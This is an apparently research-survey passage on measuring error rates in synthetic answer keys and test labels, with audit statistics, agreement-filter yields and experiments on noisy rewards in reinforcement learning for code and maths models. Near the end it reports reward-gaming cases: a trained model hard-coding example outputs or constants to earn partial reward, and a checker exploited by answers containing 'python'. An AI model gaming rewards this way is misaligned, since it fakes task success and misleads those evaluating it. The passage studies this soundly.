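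Even if a second audit found no errors, the error rate might not be zero. If a share p of the items is wrong, the chance that n random items include no wrong one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Finding no errors in 300 items is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 1%.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applies the exact version of this calculation to synthetic forecasting questions that a model judge had approved. Reviewers checked 50 question groups of each of three kinds and found no errors, which gives an upper limit of 5.82% on the error rate for each kind. Pooling all 150 groups lowers the limit to 1.98%, but this assumes that the three kinds are equally common in the full set.

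The next table shows what different sample sizes can establish.

| Items checked | Upper limit if none is wrong | 95% interval if about 12.7% are wrong | Working time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% to 24% | 12.5 hours |
| 150 | 2.0% | 8% to 19% | 37.5 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9% to 17% | 75 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 11% to 15% | 250 hours |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many audited items. The size of the full dataset hardly matters, so a random sample of 150 is about as informative for 200,000 tasks as for 10,000.

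### Other audits

*UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of contest-style problems generated for a benchmark. The pipeline keeps only programs that match a brute-force program on small inputs, then takes a vote among their outputs on large inputs. Five competitive programmers, all rated at least 2100 on Codeforces, examined 113 of the 492 problems, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. They judged 98.2% valid and rejected two, mainly because of ambiguous output specifications.

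This figure probably describes the problem statements better than the labels, because nobody could verify 50 outputs per problem in that time. When Zheng and colleagues tested the same pipeline on 80 problems with known answers, its test suites rejected 5.5% of the correct programs, and the labels for new problems are unlikely to be more reliable. As a measure of the problem statements, the audit figure is best compared with the 10% of X-Coder's tasks that were not well defined.

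In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a model write contest problems, each with a fast solution and a brute-force one. They kept a problem only if the two programs agreed on every test that the brute-force one could finish. Top competitive programmers judged 86% of the fast solutions correct before filtering and 94% after, so about 6% of the kept solutions were still wrong. The paper doesn't state how many problems the experts graded for this comparison. The rubric is also lenient, since it counts a solution as correct if its main idea is right, even if the code has minor errors that can produce wrong labels.

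A third benchmark, *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), works in the opposite direction. A model writes a program, a computer runs it to produce the test outputs, and the model then writes a problem to fit. The outputs always match the program, but the problem statement may describe a different task. DeepSeek-R1 checks whether the problem and tests match. Six professional annotators found 87.6% of the problems valid.

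Two audits of data that no agreement filter had screened give a rough baseline. In *SciCodePile* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, two experts found that the tests fully matched the prompt and accepted the reference program in 34 of 40 tasks. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), people checked 100 answers that a scoring model had selected for existing mathematics problems, and about 85% were correct.

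| Audit | Sample | What people judged | Faulty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 150 | selected solutions | 12.7% | 8% to 19% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 113 | problems | 1.8% | 0.2% to 6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | not stated | fast solutions | 6% | unknown |
| Baseline: *SciCodePile* | 40 | test suites | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| Baseline: *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* | 100 | final answers | about 15% | 9% to 23% |

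X-Coder's error rate is close to the baselines, but its filter may still have helped, since the tasks and criteria differ and X-Coder's error rate before filtering is unknown. The AutoCode comparison is better evidence of a filter's effect, because experts graded problems from the same source with and without filtering.

### What auditors miss

Many of the problems are too hard for the people checking them. Most of X-Coder's tasks, for instance, have an estimated rating of 2400 or 2600 on the Codeforces scale. By the formula behind that scale, a programmer rated 2100 has about a 9% chance of solving a problem rated 2500 in a contest. Someone who couldn't have solved a problem can miss a subtle mistake in a solution to it, even though checking a solution is easier than finding one.

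An auditor should be able to answer "unknown", as the AutoCode rubric of Zhou and colleagues allows. X-Coder's yes-or-no questions required a decision in every case. Unknown answers widen the range of possible error rates. If auditors find ten wrong keys in a sample of 150 and can't decide on another 15, the sample's error rate is between 6.7% and 16.7%.

Showing auditors the proposed answer first saves time but may lead them to accept it. For *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), three PhD students checked whether 128 mathematics problems lacked necessary information. Each document they received included DeepSeek-R1's verdict and the reason the problem was supposed to be incomplete. They disagreed with R1 in only five cases. No second group judged the problems unaided, so we can't know how many more errors independent work would have found. The annotators for Chou and colleagues also saw R1's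 notes before giving their own verdicts. It is safer for auditors to record their own answers before seeing the key.

Auditors also disagree with one another. *EDUMATH* (2025) had teachers judge 3,012 synthetic word problems that had not passed through an agreement filter. The first two teachers agreed 90.1% of the time on whether a problem was solvable, but 76.6% on whether it was accurate. Accuracy covered the solution's reasoning and readability as well as its answer, which probably explains part of the difference.

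Disagreement grows with problem difficulty. *MathDebugger* (2025), which also used unfiltered synthetic problems, measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa for questions fell from 0.88 on simple problems to 0.72 on challenging ones, and kappa for answers fell from 0.87 to 0.76.

The experts in the *UniCode* audit agreed 92.3% of the time. They therefore disagreed 7.7% of the time, about four times the 1.8% of problems that Zheng and colleagues count as invalid. If some of those disagreements were about validity, the 1.8% figure depends heavily on how they were settled.

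Auditor error can bias the result in either direction. If auditors recognise a share c of the wrong keys and mistakenly reject a share f of the right ones, and the true error rate is e, they will report

c × e + f × (1 − e)

Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong, and auditors catch 80% of those but also reject 3% of the correct ones. They will report an error rate of 4.5%, and about two-thirds of the keys they reject will be correct. On hard problems, missed errors may matter more than false rejections. If X-Coder's auditors caught only 60% of the wrong solutions and never rejected a correct one, the true error rate in the sample would be 21%, not the 12.7% they found.

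A builder can estimate c and f by mixing in problems with known answers, some with deliberately wrong keys. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) used a related test to recruit annotators for unfiltered synthetic questions. Candidates labelled sets of 10, 50 and 100 questions, and the project chose eight experts for their accuracy. Two people then judged each question and resolved disagreements together.

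### Sampling by level of agreement

With a simple random sample, auditors spend most of their time on the most common kind of item. A builder can instead divide the kept items by how strongly the solvers agreed, check some from each group, and weight each group's results by its size.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) checked synthetic labels for product descriptions. Each label marks whether a text supports a claim such as "the colour is silver". Seven models, each with three prompts, voted on every label. An expert decided the 11.1% of cases where the majority contradicted the label, and the pipeline accepted the other 88.9% automatically.

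Another expert check covered 400 of the accepted labels. It found no errors in 100 unanimous cases and 12 in 300 cases with some dissent, or 4.0%. Cases with dissent make up 52.6% of the full dataset, so they contribute 0.526 × 4.0%, or 2.1 percentage points, to its error rate. The unweighted rate was 3.0%, because the sample deliberately included a larger share of cases with dissent than the full dataset.

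The 2.1% estimate may be too low. The expert was unsure about six more labels, and counting those as wrong raises the estimate to about 3%. The calculation also assumes that the unanimous labels contain no errors, but by the rule of three, their error rate could be as high as 3%. Since they make up 36% of the dataset, that could add another 1.1 percentage points.

A second annotator, who couldn't see the first one's answers, relabelled all 400 items. Scarinci and colleagues report that the two annotators differed on five items and that the second overturned the majority on five. These counts are inconsistent, because the first annotator had overturned the majority on 12 items, so a second who differed on five must have overturned it on at least seven.

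The same method works for answer keys. In this invented example, a filter requires at least ten of 16 solvers to agree, and auditors check 100 problems from each group.

| Solvers that agree | Share of kept problems | Wrong keys among 100 checked | Contribution to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 16 | 60% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 12 to 15 | 30% | 5 | 1.5% |
| 10 or 11 | 10% | 20 | 2.0% |

The estimated error rate is 4.1%, plus or minus about 1.9 percentage points. Dividing the 26 wrong keys by 300 would give 8.7%. A random sample of 300 would have a margin of about 2.2 points, so the gain in precision is small. The main benefit is that the builder can see what a stricter threshold would do. Requiring 12 solvers to agree would keep 90% of the problems and lower the estimated error rate to 2.3%.

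An auditor can also define the groups by other information recorded for every item, such as whether a model ever solved the item. Among SWE-Gym's human-written tasks, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* found tests that reject correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Zheng and colleagues examined 115 generated problems that no model had solved and found nine (7.8%) invalid. Checking more of the unsolved problems would therefore find more faults per hour, but the builder would need to weight the results to estimate the fault rate across all items.

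An audit needs a substantial sample of the cases where all the solvers agreed, even though this group usually has the lowest error rate. It is often the largest group, and it contains the mistakes that all the solvers share. X-Coder's empty outputs would almost certainly have been in it, so an audit limited to disputed cases would have missed the most common fault in the labels.

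## What the filters discard, and what training on the rest shows

Every agreement filter discards some good problems. The production records of two large training sets suggest how many, and training runs show how well models learned from the remaining problems. Neither source directly measures how many answer keys are wrong.

### Yields by source

The seed problems for *rStar-Coder* came from eleven websites and contests, and the yield of the synthetic problems varied widely between them.

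| Source of the seeds | Synthetic problems | Kept | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Computing Olympiad | 20,610 | 7,095 | 34.4% |
| AtCoder | 88,103 | 29,096 | 33.0% |
| HackerRank | 35,959 | 11,707 | 32.6% |
| GeeksForGeeks | 116,809 | 37,060 | 31.7% |
| HackerEarth | 166,385 | 48,185 | 29.0% |
| CodeChef | 164,646 | 46,749 | 28.4% |
| Codeforces | 706,289 | 170,713 | 24.2% |
| Aizu | 100,712 | 17,386 | 17.3% |
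| Codewars | 108,565 | 8,520 | 7.8% |
| International Olympiad in Informatics | 24,760 | 1,767 | 7.1% |
| LeetCode | 32,794 | 2,282 | 7.0% |

Difficulty alone can't explain this ranking, because the two olympiads are at opposite ends and LeetCode, which has many easy problems, is last. Format may explain more. The pipeline passes each input as text to a complete program, whereas LeetCode and Codewars ask for a function. Function-style tasks also caused the empty outputs in X-Coder. *rStar-Coder* attributes the discarded problems to invalid statements or excessive difficulty but doesn't count them by cause. Some may therefore have been sound problems that didn't suit the test procedure.

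The yield for the USA Computing Olympiad is surprisingly high. QwQ-32B, which wrote the solutions, solves only 15.6% of that contest's 2025 problems, yet for 34.4% of the synthetic problems, at least 60% of its programs agreed. The comparison is rough because the 2025 set has only 12 problems. The gap suggests that the synthetic problems are easier than the contest's, or that some of the programs agreed on wrong outputs.

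Checking agreement also takes a lot of compute. With 16 solutions per problem, the pipeline had to generate about 25 million long solutions to keep 380,560, or one in 66.

One count in the paper doesn't fit the stated rule. Before choosing the fastest solution to each problem, the team had 2.25 million solutions for the kept problems, an average of 5.9 per problem, but even the 40% threshold requires seven matching solutions out of 16. Perhaps the pipeline calculated the percentage only over the programs that ran successfully. Five matching programs out of eight would then have been enough, which is a weaker check than ten out of 16.

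### Hard problems and broken ones

If a problem contradicts itself, solvers guess at different repairs and return different outputs. They also return different outputs when a problem is sound but very hard, because they fail in different ways. A rule based on agreement can't distinguish the two cases, so it removes hard problems along with flawed ones.

*rStar-Coder* lowered the threshold to 40% to keep more hard problems, but only for those derived from Codeforces problems rated above 1600. The next table shows how much difference this makes, assuming that each of 16 programs independently has a fixed chance of returning one particular set of outputs.

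| Chance that a program returns these outputs | Passes the 60% rule | Passes the 40% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 99% |
| 60% | 53% | 94% |
| 50% | 23% | 77% |
| 40% | 6% | 47% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 18% |

A problem that the solver gets right half the time has a 23% chance of surviving the stricter rule. Such problems can be very useful for training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model how a group-based update changes a model's answers to one problem. If p is the chance of a wrong answer, the speed of improvement is proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5 and peaks at p = 0.5. Improvement is about a fifth as fast at a success rate of 90%. When the solver and the model in training are about equally strong, a 60% rule therefore discards most of the problems on which the model would improve fastest.

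The table applies equally to wrong outputs, so lowering the threshold also lets in more shared mistakes. Suppose solvers attempt 1,000 hard problems. On 400 they give the right outputs half the time, on 100 they make the same mistake 40% of the time, and on the other 500 their outputs never agree. The 60% rule keeps about 97 problems, 6% of them with wrong keys, while the 40% rule keeps about 356, 13% of them with wrong keys.

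Loosening the rule can also lower the error rate. If solvers share the mistake 70% of the time on those 100 problems, the stricter rule already keeps most of them, and the looser one mainly adds right answers, so the share of wrong keys drops from 48% to 24%. An increase seems more likely in practice, because solvers usually agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones. The rate did rise in Liu's jury when three matching answers out of four were enough.

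Another weakness of a 40% threshold is that two groups of seven programs with conflicting outputs can both pass it, which is impossible at 60%. *rStar-Coder* doesn't explain how the pipeline chooses between them, and it reports no label accuracy for either threshold.

Length limits can also remove hard problems. Wu and colleagues drop solutions longer than 25,000 tokens to save compute, although their statistics include one of about 33,000. On LiveCodeBench, their trained model solved 76 of the 79 problems on which it used fewer than 10,000 tokens, but only 25 of the 96 on which it used more than 20,000. Long solutions therefore tend to come from hard problems. In another of their experiments, the tasks that led to the longest reasoning were the most useful for training.

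### GPT-5 as a second filter

After voting on the test labels, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 attempt each task at its highest reasoning setting. They discarded about 36.9% of the tasks because GPT-5's program passed none of the voted tests. In their view, a task that such a strong model fails completely is probably ambiguous or underspecified.

This rule probably removes fewer hard problems than a 60% agreement rule would. Even a slow or incomplete program usually passes a few small tests, so a score of zero is more likely to come from a fault in the task, such as in its wording, output format or labels, than from difficulty. But Wu and colleagues don't report checking any discarded tasks by hand.

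If most of the discarded tasks were faulty, voting left far more errors in the synthetic tasks than the back-test on human-written problems suggests. The second filter also misses partial errors, since one matching output is enough to keep a task. It may even miss a suite with only empty outputs, because GPT-5's program may also print nothing.

### Solutions that fail their own tests

Wu and colleagues give a figure of 23.66% for selected solutions that pass all their voted tests, but it may instead describe single attempts by R1. The human audit helps decide between these two readings.

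When a stored solution fails a stored test, at least one of the two is wrong, unless the task allows several outputs or the program ran out of time. If the figure describes selected solutions, 76% of the tasks contain such a conflict. In the audit, at most 25% of the tasks had a wrong solution or wrong labels. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, so the figure more likely describes single attempts.

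If that interpretation is right, the comparison with GPT-5 suggests that the labels don't mostly record R1's usual mistakes. If they did, R1 should have matched them more often than GPT-5, since it wrote many of the programs used in the vote. But a single R1 program matched every label on only 24% of the tasks, while a GPT-5 program did so on 67%.

GPT-5 contradicted at least one label on the remaining third of the tasks. Some of those labels must be right, because GPT-5 makes mistakes, and some of the labels it matched may be wrong. The 67% also excludes the tasks that the second filter had already removed. With those included, GPT-5 matched every label on only about 42% of tasks.

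### Training with and without the filter

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model, on 64,000 tasks to compare filtered with unfiltered solutions. The figures are the shares of LiveCodeBench problems that the model solved.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 17.5% |
| Unfiltered solutions | 47.0% |
| Selected solutions | 53.4% |

Training on the unfiltered solutions gave 82% of the total improvement, and filtering them added 6.4 points. A solution with a wrong final program can still teach a model how to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. For this reason, *rStar-Coder* keeps all of QwQ-32B's failed solutions to the human-written problems it never solved and uses them for training.

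Wu and colleagues don't say whether both sets contained the same 64,000 tasks. If the filter also discarded tasks without a clear winner, part of the 6.4-point difference may come from better tasks. Scores for the same number of tasks also vary within the paper. Another experiment with 64,000 X-Coder tasks scored 46.3%, lower than the unfiltered set, and three experiments with 32,000 tasks scored between 35.9% and 43.7%. Differences in training or scoring could explain this variation, so the 6.4-point difference is meaningful only within its own comparison.

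*rStar-Coder* compares two ways of generating the inputs on which programs had to agree, but it reports no training run without the agreement filter. The team generated inputs for 150,000 synthetic problems, either with its own method or by asking GPT-4o directly, and applied the same agreement rule to both sets. The model trained on data checked with the team's own inputs scored 44.6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 42.9% for the other model. The more demanding inputs therefore helped a little, perhaps because they exposed more wrong solutions.

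In a third comparison, Wu and colleagues replaced their strongest models with a smaller open one and removed the GPT-5 filter. With 32,000 tasks, the score fell from 35.9% to 27.7%. Because the tasks, tests and solutions also came from a different model, the drop can't be attributed to the missing filter alone.

### Why a better score doesn't mean better keys

A benchmark score depends on much more than the accuracy of the answer keys. When Wu and colleagues kept the same 200,000 tasks but replaced R1's long solutions with shorter ones from another model, the LiveCodeBench score fell from 60.3% to 43.1%. That 17.2-point drop is nearly three times the gain from filtering. Increasing the number of tasks from 32,000 to 200,000 raised the score by 19 points.

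Human-written keys don't produce a clear advantage either. In *rStar-Coder*, a model trained only on the 37,754 seed problems, which have human-written keys, scored 49.7%, compared with 46.8% for one trained only on the 380,560 synthetic problems. Training on both sets gave 57.3%. Accurate keys may have contributed to the seed problems' higher score, but those problems also had several solutions each and came from the same kinds of websites as the benchmark.

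Some models improve even when the reward is meaningless. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Of the survey's 46 studies that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and both X-Coder and rStar-Coder build mainly on this family.

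A model can also have bad habits that its score doesn't show. Wu and colleagues read 700 programs that X-Coder wrote for LiveCodeBench after reinforcement learning. In 56 of them, the model had copied the example outputs into the program, and four others returned a constant or a similar guess. Such a program can earn partial reward in training. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test, so the habit barely affected the score.

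### Rewards flipped at random

The effect of wrong rewards is easier to measure when researchers introduce them deliberately. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with reliable tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 training steps, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems, on which the untrained model scored 12.8%.

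| Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs refused | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

J is the chance that a correct program earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, the model improves if J is positive and gets worse if it is negative. Random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, so halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

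The results went in the predicted direction. Even when 20% of wrong programs were rewarded and 10% of correct ones were not, the model kept nearly three-quarters of the improvement. But the runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually catch up. The theory predicts a lasting gap if training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as it commonly does.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems, rewarding 10% of wrong answers and denying reward to 20% of correct ones. If these error rates are known, the rewards can be corrected to average 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. One correction does this by subtracting 0.1 from each reward and dividing the result by 0.7, so a pass counts as about 1.29 and a failure as about −0.14.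 Training with this correction, or with a second one that needs only the rate at which correct answers are denied reward, gave accuracy close to that of training on clean rewards.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Errors that pass the agreement check are not random flips. If a key's final answer is wrong, J for that problem is zero when the model never gives that answer and negative when it sometimes does.

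If 5% of the keys are wrong, average J over the whole set is still at least 0.90. Random flips with the same average J would slow learning slightly on every problem, whereas with wrong keys the model learns normally on 95% of the problems and may learn the wrong answer on the rest. Rad and colleagues' equations treat each problem separately, so they can't show how much a mistake learned on one problem affects others.

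Cai and colleagues also tested checker errors that depended on the format of the answer. The checker rewarded 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% in others, such as decimals. The same answer to the same problem always got the same verdict. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it, even though the random-error theory would predict slow improvement, because J was positive for both standard formats (0.75) and others (0.35). With the two corrections, accuracy rose to 31.2% and 31.9% respectively.

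This result shows that a checker's average error rate can be a poor guide to the harm it does. But the fault was in the checker and affected only some formats, whereas a wrong key causes the right answer to be rejected in every format.

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can ruin it. They summarise several experiments with systematic errors.

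| Error in the reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| The model's own wrong answers replace 10% of the keys | loss of 1.5 points on five mathematics benchmarks |
| Weak tests for MBPP problems | training reward 8.37 points too high, almost no effect on new problems |
| Any answer containing the word "python" earns the reward | accuracy of 0.6% instead of 85.6% |

The first row, from Zhu and Kang's work, is the closest match to an agreement filter's errors. The wrong keys that a filter keeps are answers that several solvers gave, so a model in training will probably arrive at many of them too. If the effect were the same in programming as in mathematics, an error rate of 12.7%, as in X-Coder's audit, would lower the score by a little under two points.

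The loss is modest because a wrong key affects only its own problem, whereas the word "python" earns a reward on every problem. But wrong keys are harder to correct for. Gupta and Joshi report that adjusting the update for the error rate failed on these keys, even with the true rate, and that only rechecking the keys helped.

Errors can also grow if the model being trained supplies the votes. In one such run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising. Stored keys from separate solvers don't change during training, so the model's errors don't feed back into them.

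### Does the noise cancel within a group?

Wu and colleagues argue that wrong test labels partly cancel. This is correct if a wrong label lowers the reward of every attempt at a problem by the same amount, because subtracting the group's mean removes any amount the rewards share. Cai and colleagues had to work around the same property. Their first correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so ordinary group scoring would cancel it, and they changed the scoring to make the correction work.

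But a wrong voted label is unlikely to lower every attempt's score by the same amount, because at least one program, and usually more than one, produced that output. Any attempt with the same mistake will pass the test that correct attempts fail. Shared mistakes are more likely in X-Coder because its fine-tuning data came largely from R1, which also took part in the vote.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as the common version of the update does, makes the problem worse. Suppose one of a suite's 20 tests covers an unusual case and wrongly labels 1 as a prime number. Five correct attempts pass 19 tests, and three that treat 1 as a prime pass all 20. The rewards differ by only 5%, but after the division the mistaken attempts score about +1.29 and the correct ones −0.77. They would get the same scores if the mistaken attempts had passed every test and the correct ones had passed none.

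The effect is weaker when the group also contains poor attempts. If four correct attempts pass 19 tests, two mistaken ones pass 20 and two others pass 10, the scores are about +0.49, +0.74 and −1.72. The correct attempts still score above zero, but below the mistaken ones. Wrong labels are therefore likely to do more harm late in training, when most attempts pass nearly every test and little else separates their scores.

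Experiments give the argument some indirect support. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within two points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards cut it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with the rewards reversed on only 30%. Errors that affect a whole group can be less harmful than scattered ones, but this depends on the model. The affected groups in these experiments were random, whereas wrong keys are concentrated on problems that solvers tend to misread.
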